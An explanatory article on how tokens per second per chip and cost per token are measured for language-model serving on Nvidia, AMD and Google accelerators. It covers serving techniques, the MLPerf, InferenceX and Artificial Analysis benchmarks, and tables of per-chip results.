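# Tokens per second per chip and cost per token across GPU and TPU generations

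## Why one chip has many throughput figures

Tokens per second per chip measures how much text an AI accelerator processes while serving a language model. A token is a chunk of text, typically a word or part of one. Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for users. Accelerators are processors built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this purpose, and Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). The cost per token is the chip's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour.

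Unlike memory size, a chip's throughput and cost per token vary with how many people it serves at once, how fast each of them gets an answer, the length of the prompts, the number format and the software. They also depend on what the person calculating them chose to count. Several of these choices can each change the result many times over, so two correct figures for the same chip may differ widely.

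### Prefill and decode

Serving a request takes two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in a single pass through the model. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It also saves intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, which the model uses later to relate new text to earlier text. This cache can be large. In *InferenceX v2* (2026), Patel, Quilici and Shan of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put it at roughly 500 MB for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model often used in benchmarks.

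Decode is the phase in which the answer appears, one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every token the chip fetches the model's weights from memory, fetches the stored context, does a comparatively small amount of arithmetic and starts again. The fetching takes most of the time. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, give the ceiling for a single user as a simple division:

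speed per user = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of the weights + size of the stored context)

A model with 70 billion parameters in FP8, an 8-bit number format, has 70 GB of weights. Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth for its H100, so the chip can read those weights about 48 times per second. Each token for a single user requires reading all the weights, which limits that user to at most 48 tokens per second, even with a very short prompt and perfect software. Nvidia rates this chip generation at about 2 quadrillion FP8 operations per second, and a token needs roughly two operations per parameter, so the arithmetic units could support some 14,000 tokens per second. Serving one user therefore leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

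Batching uses that capacity. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to the next token of every user in the batch, so serving a hundred users takes little more weight traffic than serving one. Serving software lets new requests join the batch as soon as old ones finish. Throughput per chip rises steeply with batch size, but each user waits longer for the next token because the chip has to fetch every user's stored context separately and do every user's arithmetic in each pass.

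Memory capacity limits the batch as well. On an 80 GB H100, the 70 GB model leaves at most 10 GB for the stored context of all users together. The H200 has 141 GB, according to Nvidia, and leaves 71 GB. Its bandwidth is only 43% higher, yet it has room for about seven times as much context. (Operators usually split a model of this size over several chips, which eases the squeeze on the H100.)

### The trade-off curve

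To measure this relationship, testers run the same model on the same hardware at different levels of concurrency, the number of requests in progress at the same time. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes runs with 4 requests to 64 and beyond, combined with different ways of dividing the model among chips. Each run gives one point on a graph of throughput per chip against speed per user. The testers discard every point that another point beats on both measures. The remaining points form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best throughput the testers could get at each speed.

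The curve slopes downward, with a chip's highest throughput at the slow end, where it serves a large batch of users and each receives few tokens per second. That speed may be useless for a product such as a voice assistant. Chen and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, though the bus divides its cost among dozens of passengers.

Two chips' curves can also cross, so that one chip has higher throughput at low speeds per user and the other at high speeds. According to SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Pareto frontier*, there is no universal winner along the curve. A fair comparison uses both chips' throughput at the same speed per user. Test runs rarely land on exactly the same speed, so the values are usually interpolated between measured points.

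### From throughput to cost

SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the conversion:

dollars per million tokens = hourly chip cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

If a chip costs $1.86 an hour and processes 10,000 tokens per second, it processes 36 million tokens in that hour, at about $0.05 per million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, the cost rises to about $0.52 per million tokens. The same chip could produce both figures at different points on its curve.

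Measurements show roughly this pattern. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues priced DeepSeek-R1 in FP4, a 4-bit format, on Nvidia's B200. A million output tokens cost about $0.56 at 50 tokens per second per user and around $4 at 125, so on the same hardware, 2.5 times the speed cost about seven times as much. Patel and colleagues attributed the pricing of Anthropic's "fast mode" to the same tradeoff. Anthropic had just introduced the mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, at roughly 2.5 times the speed and 6 to 12 times the price. Their explanation is plausible, though they concede that Opus and DeepSeek-R1 are different models.

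The hourly cost in these estimates is ownership cost, which covers the purchase of the chip, its power and its share of the data center. Renters also pay the cloud company's margin, so their cost per token is higher at the same throughput. The formula also applies only to a chip that is busy for the full hour. A chip that is idle half the time costs twice as much per token. Patel and colleagues exclude idle time and outages from their calculations.

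Throughput and cost per token also depend on which tokens are counted. A request to summarize a long document might have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If the $1.86-per-hour chip processes 10,000 tokens per second in total on such requests, only about 1,100 of them are output. The cost is $0.05 per million tokens if spread over all of them, but $0.47 per million if charged only to the output, nine times as much. With 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the difference is only a factor of two. Long prompts also raise total throughput because prefill takes much less chip time per token than decode. For a provider that serves DeepSeek-R1 in FP8 at 36 tokens per second per user on H200s or better, Patel and colleagues estimated a cost of at most $0.226 per million input tokens and $2.955 per million output tokens (February 2026, ownership cost). Input cached from an earlier request skips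 prefill, so counting it raises the total with almost no added computation.

Throughput per chip also depends on which chips are counted. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. If eight chips do prefill, four do decode and together they produce 12,000 output tokens per second, the throughput is 1,000 tokens per second per chip counting all twelve, or 3,000 counting only the four that decode. Patel and colleagues count only the decode chips when they report output throughput for such systems. That is reasonable for comparing how well two chips decode, but it understates the hardware an operator has to buy.

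Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has two dies with separate memories. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* explains that software such as JAX, Google's numerical computing library, lists each die as a device, so a machine with four chips shows up as eight devices. Dividing the machine's total throughput by the number of devices therefore gives half the true throughput per chip.

### Four techniques that move the curve

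FP4 reduces the amount of data the chip has to fetch from memory. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, stores each value in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 16 values. That averages 4.5 bits per value, hence Nvidia's figure of a 1.8-fold memory saving over FP8. The 70 GB model from the earlier example shrinks to about 39 GB. On a B200, which has 8 TB/s of bandwidth, this raises the ceiling for a single user from 114 tokens per second to about 200. The B200 also does FP4 arithmetic at twice its FP8 rate, which helps prefill and large batches.

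The gain from FP4 applies only to the data the operator keeps in FP4. If the stored context stays in FP8, the gain shrinks as conversations get longer. A chip without FP4 arithmetic can still store 4-bit weights, which reduces memory traffic, but it has to convert them before multiplying, so it does no less arithmetic.

Sources differ on how much quality FP4 loses compared with FP8. Nvidia says the difference is often below 1%. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) says only that there is a loss. When Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, FP8 scored very slightly higher than FP4. They warn that the test is too easy to reveal much, so the small gap is weak evidence about harder work.

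Disaggregated serving runs prefill and decode on different chips. When the two phases share a chip, each new prompt interrupts the answers other users are receiving. Software can reduce these interruptions by splitting long prompts into pieces, but the phases still compete. With separate groups of chips, the operator can tune each group and choose the ratio between them. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Patel and colleagues used up to four prefill groups per decode group at the high-throughput end of the curve, and up to four decode groups per prefill group at the fast end.

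Disaggregated serving has to send the stored context over the network before the first token of the answer can appear. Sending 500 MB over a link of 50 to 100 GB per second takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, which is tolerable for one prompt, but the traffic grows with the number and length of prompts. The technique also needs mature software. On AMD's MI355X in February 2026, it beat ordinary serving of DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 only at low speeds per user. Patel and colleagues blamed poorly optimized code, because they had predicted a clear gain from their own modeling.

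Wide expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. A layer contains 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. In a large batch, different users' tokens need different experts, so the batch as a whole uses nearly all of them. A server with eight GPUs holds 32 experts per layer on each GPU and has to read almost the entire model for every step.

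When the same model is spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU holds four experts per layer, which frees memory for the context of more users. Each time a GPU reads an expert's weights, it uses them on tokens from the users of all 64 GPUs rather than just eight. In Patel and colleagues' example, 32 chips together read one copy of the weights, about 21 GB per chip, whereas four separate eight-chip servers would read four copies.

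Spreading experts across GPUs adds communication, because in each mixture-of-experts layer every GPU has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts and then collect the results. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs over the company's fast NVLink network, at 900 GB per second per GPU in each direction. The links between ordinary eight-GPU servers carry 50 to 100 GB per second.

Placing whole experts on different GPUs stops helping when batches are small, even on a fast network. Four users can activate at most 32 of the 256 experts, so some GPUs are idle while others are overloaded, and splitting every expert across all the chips works better. In the February 2026 tests of DeepSeek-R1, a GPU in the GB200 NVL72 rack had nearly three times the throughput of a B200 in an eight-GPU server at 60 tokens per second per user, but almost no advantage at 130.

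Multi-token prediction uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. Extra components of the model predict several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. That pass takes barely longer than a normal one, because the weights have to be read from memory either way. If two predictions are accepted on average, the pass yields three tokens instead of one. Ibarra and colleagues describe the method as lossless, since the system discards any prediction that differs from what the main model would have written. This holds as long as the operator keeps the check strict. Patel and colleagues mention relaxed acceptance rules as one way a fast system's output can get worse unnoticed.

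In their article, DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 on Nvidia's serving software cost $0.251 per million total tokens without multi-token prediction and $0.057 with it, a 4.4-fold reduction (February 2026, ownership cost). The article doesn't specify the chip or the speed per user for this pair, so the figures are hard to compare with other results. A second example includes those details and shows a larger reduction. On the GB300 NVL72, at 150 tokens per second per user, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the cost fell from about $2.35 to $0.11.

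The 21-fold saving is too large to come from a few extra tokens per pass alone, and probably also reflects the shape of the curve. Guessing tokens lets the rack reach 150 tokens per second with a much fuller batch, whereas without it the rack probably reaches that speed only with very few users on each chip. The saving should be smaller at lower speeds, and it shrinks further in very large batches because the arithmetic units have little idle capacity left for checking guesses. Mixture-of-experts models also lose some of the gain because the guessed tokens may need additional experts, whose weights the chip then has to fetch. The model's developer has to train the guessing components along with the model, so an operator cannot simply add them later.

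### The chips

Hardware specifications limit a chip's throughput. Memory capacity and bandwidth both grew 2.4-fold from the H100 to the B200. Any larger gain in decode speed for a single user has to come from other changes, such as a smaller number format, multi-token prediction or spreading the model over more chips. The B200 and the GB200 have the same memory bandwidth and differ mainly in how many chips share the fast network.

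Nvidia lists 13.4 TB of memory for the whole GB200 rack, or 186 GB per GPU. It lists 20 TB for the GB300 rack, or 278 GB per GPU, but quotes 288 GB for the chip itself. AMD lists 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the MI355X, its first accelerator with FP4 arithmetic. Google Cloud lists 8-bit integers as the lowest precision of TPU v6e, which can run FP8 only by emulating it.

The figures in the network column are not directly comparable, because NVLink connects any two GPUs in a rack through a switch, while a TPU links directly only to its neighbors and sends data to distant chips through the ones in between. The years are when each chip was announced, except for AMD's chips, which are listed by launch year.

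| Chip | Year | Memory per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Lowest native precision | Chips on the fast network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | FP8 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | FP8 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | FP4 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | FP4 | 72 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | FP4 | 72 |
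| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | FP8 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | FP4 | 8 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 32 GiB | 1.64 TB/s | INT8 | 256 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 192 GiB | 7.38 TB/s | FP8 | 9,216 |

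## How the three main benchmarks measure throughput

Most published throughput figures for these chips come from three benchmarking efforts. In MLPerf Inference, chipmakers and server companies compete with systems they have tuned themselves. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, runs the System Load Test and AA-AgentPerf.

### MLPerf Inference

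MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes MLPerf Inference results twice a year. Its members choose the models, and chipmakers' employees do much of the work on the benchmark. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026), David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, writes that an Nvidia employee chaired the task force that updated the DeepSeek-R1 test and that an AMD employee was a member.

Each test has a fixed model version, fixed input data and an accuracy requirement (AIwire, 2025). Submitters can use a smaller number format only if the answers still meet that requirement. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), the closed division requires the same model as MLCommons' reference version, while the open division allows retraining or a different model. Only closed results are suitable for comparing chips. Even in that division, a vendor's engineers tune their systems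 for a known test, and an ordinary customer may not match their results.

The DeepSeek-R1 test dates from September 2025 and has three scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system receives all its prompts at once and has no delay limit, so the result lies at the slow, high-throughput end of the trade-off curve. In the server scenario, which imitates a chatbot, requests arrive at irregular intervals, whether or not the system has finished the earlier ones, and the system must keep both the wait for the first token and the time per later token within set limits. The interactive scenario, added in April 2026, requires a minimum speed per user five times as high as the server scenario does, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

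Delay limits have a large effect on the result. StorageReview reports that 288 GPUs in four GB300 NVL72 racks reached 2,494,310 tokens per second offline in the April 2026 round, but 1,555,110 in the server scenario, or about 8,660 and 5,400 output tokens per second per chip. MLPerf's official result is the total for the whole system, so any per-chip figure comes from dividing that total by the number of chips. NVIDIA also lists 250,634 tokens per second for the interactive scenario, but its list combines seven entries and doesn't give the number of GPUs behind each score, so dividing by 288 could give a figure that is far off.

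System totals also rise with the number of chips. In the September 2026 round, v6.1, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 GPUs, so the ranking is weak evidence of which chip is faster.

Vendors choose which tests to enter. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* notes that AMD had skipped DeepSeek-R1 in April. Google submitted its TPU v6e to v5.0, whose results appeared in April 2025, but no TPU to v5.1 or v6.0. Kanter's list of v6.0 submitters does include Google, which also rents out Nvidia GPUs. Google's Ironwood chip may have been absent from v6.1 too, because HardverFokusz.hu's short report on that round mentions only AMD, Nvidia and Intel hardware.

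Since v6.1, MLPerf has allowed speculative decoding in two of the interactive tests, so part of any improvement over earlier versions in those tests may come from the rule change. MLPerf publishes no prices, so any cost per token based on its results depends on someone else's estimate of the hourly cost.

MLCommons created a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, to address some of these problems. Submitters run the system at several levels of concurrency and can publish new results at any time of year (MLCommons, 2026). Each curve needs at least seven measured points, and the graph connects them with steps because a smooth line could suggest performance that nobody measured. Kanter told Nutanix that smooth lines can misrepresent performance by 20% to 30%.

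Comparing systems at a minimum speed can also mislead when they were measured at different speeds above that minimum. In November 2026, Nvidia compared its new Vera Rubin rack with the GB300 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, but the Vera Rubin was measured at 50.4 and the GB300 at 56.2. The GB300's throughput would probably have been somewhat higher at 50.4. The Vera Rubin results were also provisional because MLCommons had not yet verified them.

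### InferenceX and AgentX

SemiAnalysis chooses the models for InferenceX and runs the tests itself. For the first version, in October 2025, it picked DeepSeek-R1 because its staff believed OpenAI's large closed models had a similar architecture. It also chose a default open-source serving program for each model. Chen and colleagues asked AMD and Nvidia to submit settings close to those in their public documentation, so the results would resemble what customers get.

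InferenceX has no delay limit, and its runs at different levels of concurrency cover the whole trade-off curve. The original requests came in three sizes, with roughly 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out to represent chat, 1,000 in and 8,000 out for reasoning, and 8,000 in and 1,000 out for summarization. The prompts were random text and no two began alike, so the system could not reuse stored context from an earlier request. Chen and colleagues prevented reuse because the amount varies too much between workloads for them to pick a representative value.

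Random prompts are a poor model of requests from coding agents, which resend their whole history after every step, so nearly all of each request is text the system has already processed. Patel and Li (2026), in *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads*, used InferenceX as their example of a benchmark with fixed request lengths and argued that agents' requests follow a very different pattern.

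AgentX, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, answers most of this criticism. It replays 393 sessions that the firm's staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* explains how the benchmark does this without revealing anyone's code. A program between the user and the model records the length and timing of each request and replaces each 64-token block of text with a code. Identical blocks get the same code, so the replay can reproduce which parts of a prompt the system has already processed. The measurement lasts an hour, and each session starts at a random point between 25% and 75% of the way through, so that the agents don't all begin with an empty history.

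The median request has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and 44% of sessions involve subagents, short-lived helpers that start with a fresh context. Memory capacity matters much more under these conditions. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared the B200 with its successor, the B300, which has 50% more memory, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large mixture-of-experts model. The model's weights take up the same space on both, so the B300 system could keep about 43 million tokens of context in GPU memory, nearly twice the B200 system's 22 million.

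The replay still differs from real traffic, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that synthetic tokens replace the original text. Multi-token prediction works better on predictable text, so its benefit in AgentX may differ from that on real code. The sessions also come from one company's employees using one tool.

Another weakness is that the graph of throughput against speed per user leaves out the wait for the first token. Quilici and colleagues consider anything beyond 5 to 10 seconds barely acceptable for a live service, yet they plot points with much longer waits. In AgentX, one change to the serving program SGLang raised output throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141% and made the stream of tokens far smoother, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The graph shows only the improvement because it starts timing after the first token. SemiAnalysis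 publishes the waiting times in a separate graph, so readers need both graphs.

The rules have changed in response to disputes. Shortly before the October 2025 launch, AMD noticed that Nvidia's DeepSeek submission included a warm-up phase, which let the software compile some of its code before timing began. AMD had not realized this was possible. Chen and colleagues had never specified a rule and took the blame. The three sides agreed to ban warm-up temporarily and to make the DeepSeek runs up to five times longer to reduce the effect of the slow start.

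SemiAnalysis now checks accuracy for every point it publishes, because speed tests alone can miss serious bugs. One bug in SGLang could put stored context in the wrong place when prefill and decode ran on separate chips. The system found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a 127,500-token prompt, but it would still have scored well on speed. After the bug was fixed, it found all 128.

InferenceX depends heavily on the companies it ranks. AMD supplied GPUs for the first version, and Nvidia arranged access to a GB200 rack and B200s. Engineers from both firms helped tune the systems and fix bugs. AgentX uses AIPerf, Nvidia's load-testing tool. The code, data and logs are public, which makes favoritism easier to detect but does not equalize the effort each vendor puts in. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that after the first TPU result on AgentX, Nvidia had engineers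 working nights and weekends on a counter-submission. Some of the TPU entries came from the companies behind the serving programs SGLang and vLLM.

AMD has endorsed InferenceX, but it has also praised MLPerf Endpoints for its nonprofit governance and criticized closed benchmarks controlled by a single organization. InferenceX is open, though SemiAnalysis controls it.

### Artificial Analysis

The System Load Test keeps the number of parallel queries fixed by sending a new query whenever one finishes, and it measures throughput and speed at that load. This makes results easy to repeat, but a slow system receives fewer requests per minute. With real users, requests would keep arriving and a queue would form.

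AA-AgentPerf instead replays recorded sessions of coding agents. Artificial Analysis recorded three open models working on problems in public code repositories, and the replay simulates the pauses while the agents' tools run, typically about a second. Inputs average 27,000 tokens, far fewer than in AgentX. The test sessions are private, but vendors receive 500 others for tuning. AgentX's sessions are public, so vendors can optimize for the exact traffic they will face, although SemiAnalysis argues that most of those optimizations also help in production.

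At its launch in June 2026, AA-AgentPerf measured how many agents a system could carry at a guaranteed level of service. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets out three levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Level | Minimum speed per agent (25th percentile) | Maximum wait for the first token (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
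| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

The 25th percentile means that three quarters of requests have to reach the minimum speed, and 95% have to receive their first token within the time limit. The test program doubled the number of agents until the system failed, then searched between the last passing number and the failing one for the highest number that passed. The main result was the number of agents per megawatt.

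Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 systems for the launch, while Artificial Analysis tuned Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X itself. The firm disclosed this and warned that the H200 and MI355X might have more room for improvement. The launch results therefore reflect tuning effort as well as hardware, and probably overstate Nvidia's lead over AMD.

By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had replaced the service levels with a trade-off curve, measured at fixed levels of concurrency. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* still uses the 25th percentile for speed, but the main result is now total throughput per megawatt, per chip or per dollar of hourly rent. The total includes input tokens, even those the system reads from its cache. For a request with 27,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, the median output length, output makes up about 0.6% of the total. The result therefore isn't comparable to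 an MLPerf score, which includes only output tokens.

### Why the rankings can differ

Which of two chips is better can depend on how fast each user needs tokens. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis tested GLM-5, a Chinese open model, on an eight-GPU B200 server with TileRT, a program that serves one user at a time. With 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, that user received 340 tokens per second, according to the company's *InferenceX Articles*. The fastest result on a GB300 NVL72 was 181 tokens per second per user. But the GB300 could process about 240 tokens per second per chip, input included, while giving each user 154, and the B200 processed only 160 per chip. The B200 ran in FP8 and the GB300 in FP4. On these results, a buyer who needs 300 tokens per second per user would choose the B200, but the GB300 would be the better choice if 150 were enough.

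Results also depend on the model. HardverFokusz.hu reports that AMD's platform beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B in MLPerf v6.1. Llama 2 70B is a dense model that fits on a single chip, so it makes little use of the GB200's main advantage, the fast network across the rack. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far too large for one chip, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's most competitive systems were its racks.

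Software updates can change a result within days. Before August 21, 2026, the MI355X running SGLang matched the B200 running vLLM in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX. Improvements to vLLM then put the B200 ahead. The B200 was already ahead when both chips ran SGLang. MLPerf lets each vendor use its own best software, whereas SemiAnalysis gives more weight to the open-source programs that most customers use. AMD's in-house serving program, ATOM, can therefore help AMD more in MLPerf than in SemiAnalysis's benchmark.

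The ranking of systems can also depend on the unit of comparison. On the model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers beat Nvidia's racks in throughput per dollar, partly because a GPU in a rack costs more to own. Artificial Analysis' power figures cover only the GPU and its memory, not the rack's network switches, so a rack's throughput per megawatt looks higher than it would if the figures included all the power it draws.

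## Measured throughput and cost, chip by chip

MLPerf's DeepSeek-R1 test gives the most complete recent set of per-chip scores for NVIDIA's hardware. The table shows output tokens per second per chip. The 2025 figures are NVIDIA's own, and the 2026 totals come from NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*. The answers must reach 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy. The server scenario requires at least 12.5 tokens per second per user and the interactive scenario about 67.

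| Chip | Offline, Sept 2025 | Server, Sept 2025 | Offline, Sept 2026 | Server, Sept 2026 | Interactive, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,253 | 556 | – | – | – |
| B200 | – | – | 7,364 | 7,015 | – |
| B300 | – | – | 8,567 | 5,557 | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | 4,024 | 2,327 | 7,261 | 5,550 | 3,337 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 5,842 | 2,907 | 9,393 | 7,042 | 3,612 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | – | – | 16,435 | 16,332 | 9,066 |

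The H200 results are unverified, and the Vera Rubin results are previews. The GB200 and GB300 runs used one rack of 72 GPUs in 2025 and 288 GPUs in 2026, except in the 2026 interactive scenario, which also used 72. The B200 system had 8 GPUs and the B300 system had 16.

The GB300's offline throughput per chip has barely moved since April 2026. Its score was 5,842 in September 2025, about 8,660 in April 2026 and 9,393 in September, but the April figure comes from a run on four racks. In the April round, the cloud company Nebius got 9,360 per chip from a single rack, and NVIDIA lists 9,821 as the GB300's best result. The four-rack runs improved by 8% offline and 30% in the server scenario. Some of that is probably better scaling, since NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the September run on four racks kept 99% of the single-rack throughput per chip.

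CoreWeave, another cloud company, adds a GB200 result between the chip's offline and interactive scores. In the first round of MLPerf Endpoints, in 2026, it measured 6,496 output tokens per second per chip, with 68 GPUs handling 16,384 requests at once. That averages at most 27 tokens per second per user.

AMD says its new MI455X reached 21,333 tokens per second per GPU offline on DeepSeek-R1 in November 2026, 30% above Vera Rubin's preview score (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar, which implies that it assumes roughly equal hourly costs for the two chips. MLPerf Inference had no round in November, so the throughput figure is a vendor's claim for now.

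Throughput is far lower when the requests come from agents with long histories. In MLPerf Endpoints in November 2026, the GB300 produced about 46 output tokens per second per chip on the open model Kimi K3, at 56 tokens per second per user. Vera Rubin produced about 1,294 per chip at 50 per user, though this result is provisional. NVIDIA ran the chips under very different loads, with one request per chip on the GB300 and 32 per chip on Vera Rubin.

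### Software gains on unchanged hardware

Part of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 columns comes from gains on the same hardware. The next table lists those gains, as reported by NVIDIA, Patel and colleagues, and AMD (2026).

| Chip | Test | Period | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf server | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 2.77x |
| GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf offline | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 1.68x |
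| GB300 NVL72 | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf server | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 1.52x |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1, InferenceX, FP4 and FP8 | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | 2x at some speeds |
| MI355X | DeepSeek-R1, InferenceX, FP4 | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | almost 2x |
| H200 | DeepSeek-R1, InferenceX | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | none |
| MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Pro, InferenceX | under a month, to June 2026 | over 100x |

The 2.77-fold gain is from a full rack in 2025 to a run on only eight GB300 GPUs in 2026. Nebius' full rack reached 7,994 tokens per second per chip, so the gain between full racks is 2.75-fold. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to faster GPU routines, merging several routines into one, and dividing prompts more evenly among the GPUs.

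Patel and colleagues write that the H200's throughput stayed flat because its software had been excellent from the start and already ran close to the chip's theoretical limit on this workload. The MI355X's throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, rose 100-fold in a month. A new chip's first scores can therefore be much too low, while an older chip's are usually close to final.

Cost reductions are harder to interpret without the speed per user. NVIDIA says the cost of serving GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on a B200 fell from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months of launch, through software alone. It cites InferenceX but gives no speed, so the two costs may have been measured at different speeds.

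### Eight-GPU servers against racks

Comparing the B200 with the GB200 mostly shows the value of the rack's network. In InferenceX in February 2026, the GB200's lead on DeepSeek-R1 shrank from nearly threefold at 60 tokens per second per user to almost nothing at 130. Patel and colleagues explain that at high speeds the batches are small enough for the work to fit on eight GPUs, which NVLink already connects in an ordinary server. A GPU in the rack also costs more per hour, so at 130 tokens per second per user the GB200 cost more per million tokens.

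In MLPerf the rack has no lead at low speeds either. The B200 server beat the GB200 per chip in September 2026, narrowly offline and by 26% in the server scenario. Different companies submitted those results, on systems of very different sizes. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* allows a cleaner comparison, because one company ran all four systems in the same round (DeepSeek-R1, April 2026, output tokens per second per chip):

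| System | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 8 GPUs | 7,323 | 6,462 |
| B300, 8 GPUs | 8,665 | 7,552 |
| GB300 NVL72, 8 GPUs | 9,543 | 8,064 |
| GB300 NVL72, 72 GPUs | 9,360 | 7,994 |

The full rack had slightly less throughput per chip than eight of its GPUs. It may have been running as nine separate groups, each with its own copy of the model. NVIDIA mentions wide expert parallelism, the technique that depends most on the rack's network, only for the interactive scenario. If the other runs didn't use it, they are weak evidence of how much the network helps, and InferenceX is better evidence.

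System size and tuning can also matter more than the choice of chip. In the server scenario, the 16-GPU B300 system from September produced 5,557 tokens per second per chip, compared with 7,552 for Nebius' 8-GPU system in April.

The rack's higher price is therefore worth paying mainly at medium speeds on large mixture-of-experts models. Even then it depends on the model, since the B200 and B300 servers cost less per token than the rack in Quilici and colleagues' August 2026 tests of MiniMax M3.

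### AMD's chips

AMD first entered the MI300X in MLPerf in August 2024, with Llama 2 70B, and described the result as strong against Nvidia's H100, according to AIwire's *AMD Achieves Strong MLPerf Inference Results with Instinct MI300X GPUs* (2024). Later chips can be compared on the same model. All scores below are offline, in output tokens per second per chip.

| Chip | GPUs in the system | Date | Throughput per chip |
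|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 16 | Sept 2025 | 1,699 |
| H200 | 8 | Sept 2025 | 3,923 |
| B200 | 8 | Sept 2025 | 8,221 |
| MI355X | 8 | Sept 2025 | 11,631 |
| MI355X | 8 | April 2026 | 12,935 |
| B200 | 8 | Sept 2026 | 12,838 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Sept 2026 | 12,417 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | Sept 2026 | 15,779 |

The 2025 figures come from a chart in Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*. The chart is labeled open division, where submitters may alter the model, so its figures are only a rough guide. The April figure comes from a sample run in AMD's instructions for reproducing its MLPerf results, and the last three come from NVIDIA's list of closed-division results.

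On these numbers, the MI355X has nearly seven times the MI300X's throughput, though its memory is only 1.5 times as large and as fast. FP4 explains some of the difference. The MI300X result also looks weak for the hardware, since the chip has more memory and bandwidth than the H200 but less than half its score. Immature software or the connection between its two servers may have held it back. The MI355X also loses some throughput in larger systems, dropping from 11,631 per chip on 8 GPUs to 10,129 on 64 in the same chart.

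The MI355X and the B200 are close on Llama 2 70B. DeepSeek-R1 is a harder test of AMD's software because it is too large for one chip and benefits from several techniques at once. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues compared the two chips on it in FP8, with prefill and decode on separate GPUs and both chips running the open-source program SGLang. The MI355X was slightly ahead at some medium speeds and slightly behind at the lowest and highest speeds. On a single server in FP8, the MI355X had more throughput per dollar of ownership cost than the B200, but the B200 led when it ran Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM.

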